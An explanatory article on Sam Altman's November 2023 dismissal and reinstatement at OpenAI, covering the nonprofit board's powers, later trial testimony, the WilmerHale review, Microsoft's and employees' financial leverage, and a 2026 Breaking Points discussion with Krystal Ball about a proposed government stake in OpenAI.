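# Krystal Ball on Sam Altman's Firing and Return at OpenAI in November 2023

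## OpenAI's structure and the five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal were losing their seats. OpenAI was unusual in that a charity controlled it. The charity's directors had a duty to its mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could do most valuable work better than people) should benefit everyone, and no comparable duty to shareholders. One reading of the episode is that profit prevailed over safety and nonprofit control, which would fit the politics of the American commentator Krystal Ball.

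Ball is a former MSNBC host who ran for Congress in Virginia as a Democrat in 2010 and lost. From 2018 she was the left-wing host of Rising, an online morning show from the Washington newspaper The Hill, with Saagar Enjeti as her co-host for most of that time. In an interview with Balu (2020), *Meeting Krystal Ball*, she said, "I consider myself a left populist," and added that Enjeti describes himself as a right populist. They disagree about a lot, but both want government to do more for working-class people, and Ball said she no longer gives anyone in power the benefit of the doubt, whatever their party. Some critics on the left objected to the partnership. Nathan Robinson, editor of the magazine Current Affairs, argued that nobody on the left should have anything to do with right-wing populism. Ball replied that it is morally irresponsible not to find allies where one can, according to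 The Intercept's *Should the Populist Left Work With the Populist Right* (2020). She and Enjeti left The Hill in 2021 and that June started Breaking Points, a daily political news show on YouTube and as a podcast. Its Apple Podcasts listing, *Breaking Points with Krystal and Saagar*, promises "fearless anti-establishment" coverage. Since September 2022 a second left–right pair, Ryan Grim and Emily Jashinsky, has also hosted on the channel, usually on Wednesdays, so an opinion on Breaking Points is not necessarily Ball's.

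### A company under a charity

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and keep the mission. They created a capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose terms OpenAI (2019) published. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

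Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The subsidiary's later operating agreement, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain quotes, also puts the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to generate a profit.

Control lay with the nonprofit board, that is, the directors of the charity. Under the 2019 rules only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, payouts included. By 2023, according to Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, no director could hold a financial interest at all. (The board's own statement that November made a narrower claim, that the independent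 directors held no equity.)

The directors also had a power that boards of ordinary companies lack. They alone decided if and when OpenAI had reached AGI. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* notes that OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. On paper, a few directors who held no shares could decide that the company's most valuable product was outside its largest investor's licence.

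Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It had a claim on OpenAI's profits, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024) put at 75% until Microsoft recovered its capital, then 49% up to a cap. It was even doubtful whether Microsoft counted as an owner. OpenAI's website called it a minority owner until December 2023. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website* reported that OpenAI then changed the wording to "minority economic interest" without an announcement.

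The venture capital firms were in an even weaker position. Mathews reported that Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Sequoia and a16z had bought their shares through tender offers, in which employees of a private company can sell shares to outside investors at a set price. Those shares came with no board seats. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that the holders also could not vote out directors they disliked, as shareholders normally can. Microsoft did have one kind of leverage that was not in any governance document, because OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres.

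Altman had presented this arrangement as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quoted the remark after the board had fired him. The 2023 arrangement no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, which means it must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

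### The six directors

The board had eight members in 2019 and six in November 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

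Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes were enough because the board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left, and the board had not replaced them.

### From dismissal to return

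**Friday 17 November.** OpenAI (2023) posted the announcement on its website at about midday in California. The only reason it gave was that the board had concluded, after a review, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to give up the chair but stay on as an employee. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported that he quit that afternoon and wrote on X that he had not known the meeting was going to happen, even though he chaired the board. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

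Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cites. In his first response, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he said Microsoft was committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team", and did not mention Altman.

Nobody outside knew what Altman had supposedly been less than candid about. The Associated Press (2023) asked OpenAI and got no immediate answer. The announcement listed the four remaining directors, so readers could work out whose votes had carried the decision. But anyone who attributed the dismissal that day to safety, money or personal conduct was relying on something other than the board's statement.

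**Saturday and Sunday, 18–19 November.** By Saturday, reporters had heard that the board was discussing Altman's return. Investors were pushing for it, and OpenAI's managers were negotiating with the directors. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes a later staff letter, which said the managers had proposed that the directors resign and hand over to a "qualified board". Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, tried to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman came back to the headquarters on Sunday.

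The talks failed late that evening, and the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. The public learned the result that night through a leak, but knew only fragments of the terms that had decided it. DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft* relays the report by the technology news site The Information, which cited a message from Sutskever to staff.

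**Monday 20 November.** Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) reports that the post appeared just before 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday. It was still Sunday in California, and Microsoft's own page dates the post to 19 November. To anyone following the news that morning, the story seemed to be over, with Altman working for Microsoft.

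Altman's move to Microsoft was not yet settled. Later on Monday, Nadella told interviewers that he could not say who would be running OpenAI the next morning, and that he would back Altman at either company. In his message to staff at the end of the month, included in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman presented the Microsoft job as the fallback, thanking Microsoft for being ready to take everyone in "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

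Meanwhile, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter that threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs, unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of 700 employees had signed. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which carried reporting by the Financial Times and Bloomberg. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days before and now publicly apologised for it, without saying that he would leave the board.

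The letter also shows how little anyone had heard about the reasons for the dismissal. The signatories complained that the directors had produced no evidence for their allegations, and Shear, the new interim chief executive, promised to investigate the process behind the dismissal, as PYMNTS reported. OPB wrote of an "apparent rift" over how to balance safety against the release of new products, and The New York Times reported that Sutskever had worried about how fast Altman was bringing technology to market. The safety explanation was therefore circulating widely by Monday, but it came from reporters and their sources, while the board itself had publicly cited only a lack of candour.

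**Tuesday 21 November.** D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out that morning, and investors were looking into legal action to force them to reverse course. Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, had told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning. Anyone commenting during the day on Tuesday knew that nearly all the staff had revolted but could not know whether the revolt would succeed.

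The attempt to bring Altman back succeeded that night. At 10:15 p.m. Pacific time, Microsoft updated its page with statements from Altman, who wrote that he was looking forward to returning to OpenAI, and Nadella, who was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board". *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported the news at 1:51 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday. Because of the time difference, some accounts date the return to 21 November and others to the 22nd.

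**Wednesday 22 November and after.** DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), citing OpenAI's announcement on X, reported that the new board would consist of Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* noted that only D'Angelo kept a seat among the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman and Brockman did not regain their own seats at this point, so Altman's victory was incomplete.

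The formal handover came a week later, on 29 November. Murati returned as chief technology officer, and Taylor, as chair, promised an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board when the crisis began, received one as a non-voting observer. On 8 December Taylor named two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to carry out the review.

In May 2024, Toner gave the first public account of the directors' reasons for firing Altman. More details emerged in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Jurors saw texts from the days of the ouster in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad" and she replied, according to CBS News, "Sam this is very bad." Toner testified by video that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" among themselves and, according to Newsday, had not pointed to a single cause.

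## What Krystal Ball and Breaking Points said

It is unknown what Ball said about Altman's firing while it was happening. A search for the last two weeks of November 2023 found no recording, transcript or description of a Breaking Points segment on OpenAI, and no episode on the subject from her other podcast, Krystal Kyle & Friends. The only Breaking Points episode found from the days after Altman's return is a Sunday edition, Breaking Points' *11/26/23* (2023). Its description lists Ryan Grim's new book on left-wing members of Congress, swing voters, Australian unions, the consultancy McKinsey and the car workers' strike. The weekday shows may still have covered OpenAI.

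So there is no evidence that Ball ever argued that profit had prevailed over safety and nonprofit control at OpenAI, and no way to tell whether she has changed her mind about the firing.

Ball and Enjeti did discuss Altman and the ownership of OpenAI at some length two and a half years later, in Breaking Points' *6/8/26* (2026). By then OpenAI was a public benefit corporation preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither host mentioned the events of 2023 or the nonprofit. Microsoft came up only as an example from the dot-com years.

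### Why Altman would want the government as a shareholder

The guest on 8 June was Jeff Stein, an economics reporter who had just broken a story about OpenAI and the Trump administration. According to Stein, OpenAI had proposed that the federal government become one of its largest shareholders when the company went public. OpenAI would give the government the shares for free. Donald Trump had since confirmed that he was talking to the heads of the largest AI companies about government stakes. Stein could not remember the head of any other company making such an offer, and asked the hosts why they thought Altman had done so.

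Stein first said that under the plan Altman would "effectively" cede control of the company. Later in the interview he guessed that Trump had in mind 5 or 10% of each company, with the private owners still in charge. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile because they differ on who would control OpenAI. A shareholder with 5% of the votes could not dismiss Altman the way four directors of the charity did in 2023.

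One of the hosts answered Stein's question by saying the "most straightforward reading" was that OpenAI's leaders were themselves afraid of a bubble and wanted to be sure of a government bailout. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have more reason to rescue the company in a crash. (The transcript has no speaker labels, so many of the hosts' remarks could be either Ball's or Enjeti's.)

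Stein said this was the main criticism he had heard, but he was only half convinced, because the government would have paid nothing for its shares and so would have no investment to recover. That objection is fairly weak, since an owner who got shares for free still loses money when they fall. There is a better objection. Earlier in the show, after a day when chip stocks lost more than $1.2 trillion in value, a host said that spending on data centres now exceeded all public infrastructure spending in the United States and that "the entire economy is bet on this". If that is even roughly right, a government would be under heavy pressure to step in whether or not it owned shares, and Altman would have little need to give any away.

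Stein's own explanation had more to do with regulation. He described a fight inside the administration. David Sacks, who had left by then, spoke for those who wanted almost no federal oversight of AI, while Pete Hegseth's defence department had begun to argue that the technology was dangerous enough to need some. A government that earned money from AI companies might be slower to regulate them. The speakers then applied the same reasoning to voters. If the government paid each citizen a dividend from its AI shares, stricter rules would shrink the payment, and the public might also lose interest in regulation. One of the speakers admitted that the sums probably did not add up. But a host thought the companies needed to offer people something, because all the public could see so far was rising electricity prices and "a bunch of oligarchs".

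One of the hosts said AI companies believe that the fewer restraints they face and the more irresponsible they are, "the more they're gonna profit" and the more likely they are to win the race to AGI. The host doubted this and cited Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which had been "not perfect, but the most responsible on the safety front" and also very successful. On that view, a company can take safety seriously and still make money, though its managers may not believe it.

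Stein said Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration, and his sources gave him the impression that the company was much less keen on the idea. He said OpenAI might have been so unpopular that it had to offer the public money, or the offer might have had more to do with Altman's closeness to the administration, but he did not choose between these explanations.

### Where Ball and Enjeti differed

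One long passage is certainly Ball's. The speaker responds to Stein's points and ends by asking Enjeti whether he agrees, so it must be her, although the summary published with the transcript credits the best-known line to Stein. Ball said of AI that "it is both a bubble and it is going to be extraordinarily transformational", and added that her view could change as she learned more.

She was building on a comparison of Stein's. Microsoft's market value peaked at 6% of American GDP in 1999 and fell to 3% after the dot-com crash, while the chip maker Nvidia had recently come close to 20%. Microsoft went on to do very well, and the internet did change the world, but people who bought at the top still overpaid. (The comparison leaves out profits, so it cannot show by itself that Nvidia is overpriced.)

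Ball also suspected a bubble because of competition, a point she credited to conversations with Zack Exley, a political organiser. She said that most start-ups and other companies were using DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because it was almost as good and far cheaper. If that continued, AI might become something like a utility, cheap and available everywhere, and no American company would reach the dominant position that investors were paying for. AI could then transform the economy without making OpenAI "fabulously successful".

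Enjeti was less sure, saying "I go back and forth." He had seen reports of people inside companies who hardly used AI, but he had also read that one company, whose name he could not recall, spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's services in one month. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in billions even though customers could already choose DeepSeek. He attributed their losses to the scale of their spending and thought they had a technological edge, at least for customers who needed the most advanced models. This is a reasonable reply to Ball, who gave no figures for how widely companies used DeepSeek. It does not settle whether the American companies were worth what investors were paying, and Enjeti conceded that her point about utilities still stood.

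Enjeti then returned to the government stake, suggesting that OpenAI wanted to become "too big to fail" by tying itself to a president who already liked taking shares in companies. In his view, the government would then bend its rules to keep the AI companies in business, and might one day ban cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek. A ban would remove the competition that Ball expected to hold down American profits. He and Ball therefore disagreed mostly about how strong OpenAI's business was. Enjeti, the right populist of the pair, was at least as suspicious of the politics of Altman's offer as anyone else in the conversation.

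Neither host said who should own or control OpenAI. One had mentioned Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to take about half of each large AI company through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Trump had been emphasizing what he and Sanders had in common on economics. Stein objected that Sanders wanted to seize control and share the gains among all citizens, whereas Trump would take a small stake and leave the owners in charge. A host called this a "very important note" and ended the interview.

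## Was Altman fired over safety?

The directors did not cite safety when they announced Altman's firing, and most of what they have said since is about honesty. The view that profit beat safety, which Ball is not known to have put forward herself, assumes that they fired him over safety. They may have feared that he was putting products ahead of safety, or they may have stopped believing what he told them. The explanation kindest to Altman is that they were inexperienced and misjudged him. Safety and honesty overlap considerably here, because some of the statements the directors came to disbelieve were about safety checks.

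### The case for a safety motive

Several of the directors who voted against Altman worried about safety. Toner told the court in Musk's lawsuit that she works mostly on "catastrophic risks" from AI. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted creating safe AGI as one such goal (The Star, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*). McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit company when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice).

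In May 2024 Toner and McCauley, who had both voted to fire Altman, wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". That is very close to the view that the firing was a conflict between profit and safety. The same month Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on keeping very advanced AI under human control, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brockman responded with a post that thanked Leike and explained the company's thinking on strategy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products.

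The most striking evidence for a safety motive comes from the weekend after the dismissal. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, which became public that autumn as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This account relies on Sutskever's memory, and he gave it in reply to questions from OpenAI's own lawyer. If it is accurate, at least one director was willing to lose the company rather than abandon what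 she saw as its mission.

But that concerns what the directors would accept once Altman was gone, and a merger could also have been a way to find a new chief executive quickly. Leike and Campbell were not on the board. Toner was. In 2024, in her first long account of the firing, she rejected the most popular version of the safety story, that a technological advance had frightened the directors into acting.

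### What Toner said the board could not believe

Toner's explanation, in an interview on The TED AI Show, was that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, supported her on this at the trial. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release without any communication to the directors. (Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit.)

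In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published more examples in an excerpt from a book about OpenAI. Several involve the Deployment Safety Board, a committee OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner's testimony appears to cover the same episode. She said the directors learned only afterwards that Microsoft had released a version without approval, and added, according to Local News Matters (2026), "I was used to the board not being informed about things."

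In another of Hagey's examples, which was unrelated to safety, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. This meant investors in OpenAI would receive none of the fund's profits. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

Toner's own paper then made matters worse. Altman asked to speak to her after it came out, and she testified that its content concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. By her account, he then lied to other directors to push her off the board, while they were already discussing whether to fire him. Altman had some reason to be annoyed. Sutskever thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing Toner. A chief executive may reasonably object when a director publicly favours a competitor,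 so the serious part of her complaint is the alleged lying.

Altman testified under oath that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he replied that he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. Brockman's view of the dismissal is known mostly second-hand. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Brockman and Altman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup".

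Miscommunication could explain almost any one of these incidents. Someone can honestly confuse one approval with three, for example. Toner said that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, but that years of such incidents convinced all four directors. If the mistakes were honest, some should have left the board knowing more than it needed to, but all the ones on her list left it knowing less than it should have. But she and her colleagues drew up the list, and they had no reason to include the times Altman told them everything.

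### The memo and the inexperienced board

Sutskever made the fullest case against Altman. He said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he talked to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

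The memo looked weaker after Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about it. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. One passage stated that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever had never asked Lightcap about it. He also hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He did know firsthand that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

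In the memo's section on safety, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. In the deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had been for or against a review, though he had believed at the time that he knew. He did not withdraw the accusation, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

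Murati had that knowledge. In May 2026 she told jurors that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the committee, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that she checked with Kwon, and that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without the committee's review, after Altman had told the board that it did not need one. This is now the best-supported safety allegation, although the testimony does not settle whether the rules required a review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts.

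Murati's evidence also helps Altman. She said that he created chaos and was at times deceptive, including with her, but she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. Someone could therefore believe much of what the board believed and still think the firing was a mistake. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He seriously misjudged the employees, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way about losing Altman, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

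All this counts heavily against how the directors fired Altman, but it is weaker evidence that they were wrong about him. Toner and her colleagues did not rely on the memo for events they had seen themselves, such as the launch of ChatGPT.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, based on interviews with more than 100 people and repeated conversations with Altman. They found no single act that explained the dismissal. In an interview about the article, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described "a small accumulation of detailed patterns of behavior" that convinced Sutskever and others that Altman could not be trusted with a technology like AI. The allegations ranged from trivial boasts to the claim that he had deceived directors and executives about safety-testing requirements. Altman acknowledged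 to them some problems of this kind, which he attributed to being a people pleaser. He also said he had changed over time and had had to adapt to circumstances. Farrow did not accept the harshest descriptions of Altman, and he thought the old board had handled the dismissal badly and with too little transparency.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had finished its review of the firing, after dozens of interviews and an examination of more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the findings that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman.

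The lawyers found fault with the old board too, because it had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They found that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's reasons, which means the directors sincerely thought Altman had not been candid with them. The summary includes no finding on whether the directors were right.

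Taylor and Summers had hired WilmerHale as a special committee of the new board. Both had become directors as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Altman later testified that one of his conditions for returning was a new board that "would work with me". The board gave him back his seat on the day the review ended (OpenAI, 2024). OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that the company published only the summary, not the report itself. Outsiders therefore cannot see what the lawyers concluded about the GPT-4 approvals or GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too far removed to judge the investigation.

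The people who commissioned the review therefore had an interest in ending the matter quietly. But its finding about motive is credible within its limits, because Toner, who had no such interest, also attributed the dismissal to lost trust. D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, sat on the board that later unanimously endorsed him.

### Safety checks as a question of honesty

The finding seems to conflict with Toner's sworn testimony only if safety and honesty are separate subjects. She told the court that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that, in the same testimony, she named his honesty and his resistance to oversight as the grounds for removing him. McCauley connected the two subjects by saying that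 the nonprofit structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. The directors did not test models themselves, so if Altman told them that a committee had approved a feature when it had not, they could not know whether anyone had checked it. They could then dismiss him without holding any view on whether the feature was dangerous, and OpenAI could truthfully write that product safety was not the reason.

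Doubts about Altman's honesty explain more of the record than safety concerns do, because they cover the startup fund, the alleged campaign against Toner and the conflicting promises to executives, as well as the approvals. They are also a reason for dismissal that isn't specific to charities. Some critics Farrow interviewed saw the problem simply as bad management. They argued that even a company interested only in profit cannot have a chief executive who tells different people different things.

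The evidence therefore does not show that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous product, slow the company down or turn away investors' money. No one has shown that he misreported the safety approvals for financial gain either, although skipping a review does get a product to customers sooner. The evidence does support the part of the reading about nonprofit control. Four directors of a charity concluded that they could not supervise its chief executive, partly because of what he had told them about safety checks, and they used their strongest power, which was to fire him. In a podcast interview quoted in California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman said that the board could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

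## Did money decide the outcome?

Money mattered a great deal, but it was not the only reason the staff revolted. The board could legally fire Altman, but it could not keep OpenAI running without the employees who wanted him back. They could leave together because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many were about to sell shares at a price that depended on his return. OpenAI's nonprofit has since kept more power than some critics predicted in November 2023.

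### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI

OpenAI depended on outside money in 2023. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the company had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Revenue had since grown to about $80 million a month, but nobody outside the company knew whether that covered its costs. The chips needed to run ChatGPT were also so scarce that OpenAI could not easily move to another supplier.

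In January 2023, Microsoft promised OpenAI a further $10 billion. By November it had paid only a fraction of this, and a large part was to come as cloud computing instead of cash (Albergotti, 2023, *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*). Microsoft was also better placed to survive a split, because its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would let it keep running the existing models on its own servers.

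Kahn thought Nadella could threaten to withhold computing power and the next payment until the board took Altman back. OpenAI might have had a good legal case, but Microsoft could have done serious damage before a court heard it. Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report that other investors hoped to use lawsuits and this kind of pressure from Microsoft. No evidence has emerged that Microsoft made the threat. According to court documents that GeekWire examined, Microsoft's 2019 contract gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. But the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

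Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff. By Saturday evening, little more than a day after Altman's dismissal, its lawyers had papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee. That would match the employees' pay and their unvested equity (stakes OpenAI had promised them but they did not yet own). Nadella later testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse to see them go to competitors.

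Toner told the court that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the charity's mission. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her saying that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her testimony is the best evidence that Microsoft's money affected the result, because she had held out against Altman and it explains why she gave way. Sutskever had changed sides earlier for a similar reason. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and described the decision to reinstate Altman as "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

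### What the staff stood to lose

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's employees were weeks away from a large payout. They held profit participation units, which entitled them to part of any future profits, rather than ordinary shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer for these units that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that, by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told them they expected the sale to fail or the price to drop. On Monday, Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the buyers had not yet sent the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

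*OpenAI governance by force*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimated that an engineer who had been at OpenAI for two years had about $8 million of units to sell. Few employees could have sold that much at once. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more, and $1 billion would have covered only 125 people selling $8 million each. Split equally among all 770 employees, it would have come to about $1.3 million each.

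The units people kept were also at risk. Some investors were considering writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* described this as an apparent attempt to pressure the board.

The venture capital firms had leverage mostly through the staff. Kahn pointed out that the firms gave employees a reason to leave, or at least to threaten to, by threatening to abandon the tender offer. Shontell said she understood that one of the firms had helped draft the staff letter, but she did not name the firm or say how she knew. If she was right, the revolt was less spontaneous than it looked, though the people who signed may still have meant it.

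The employees had strong financial reasons to sign. They could have found well-paid work elsewhere, but they could not easily have replaced the value of the units they already owned. Microsoft had made them an offer, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly promised to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune reported.

Wccftech relayed a Business Insider report in which current and former employees said the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff and some people felt pressure to sign. If so, signing was a low-risk way to protect the tender offer, and the number of signatures is a poor measure of devotion to Altman. It is also a poor measure of greed. According to an account carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, the safety worker who testified about OpenAI's growing commercial focus, signed because she feared the staff would otherwise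 end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

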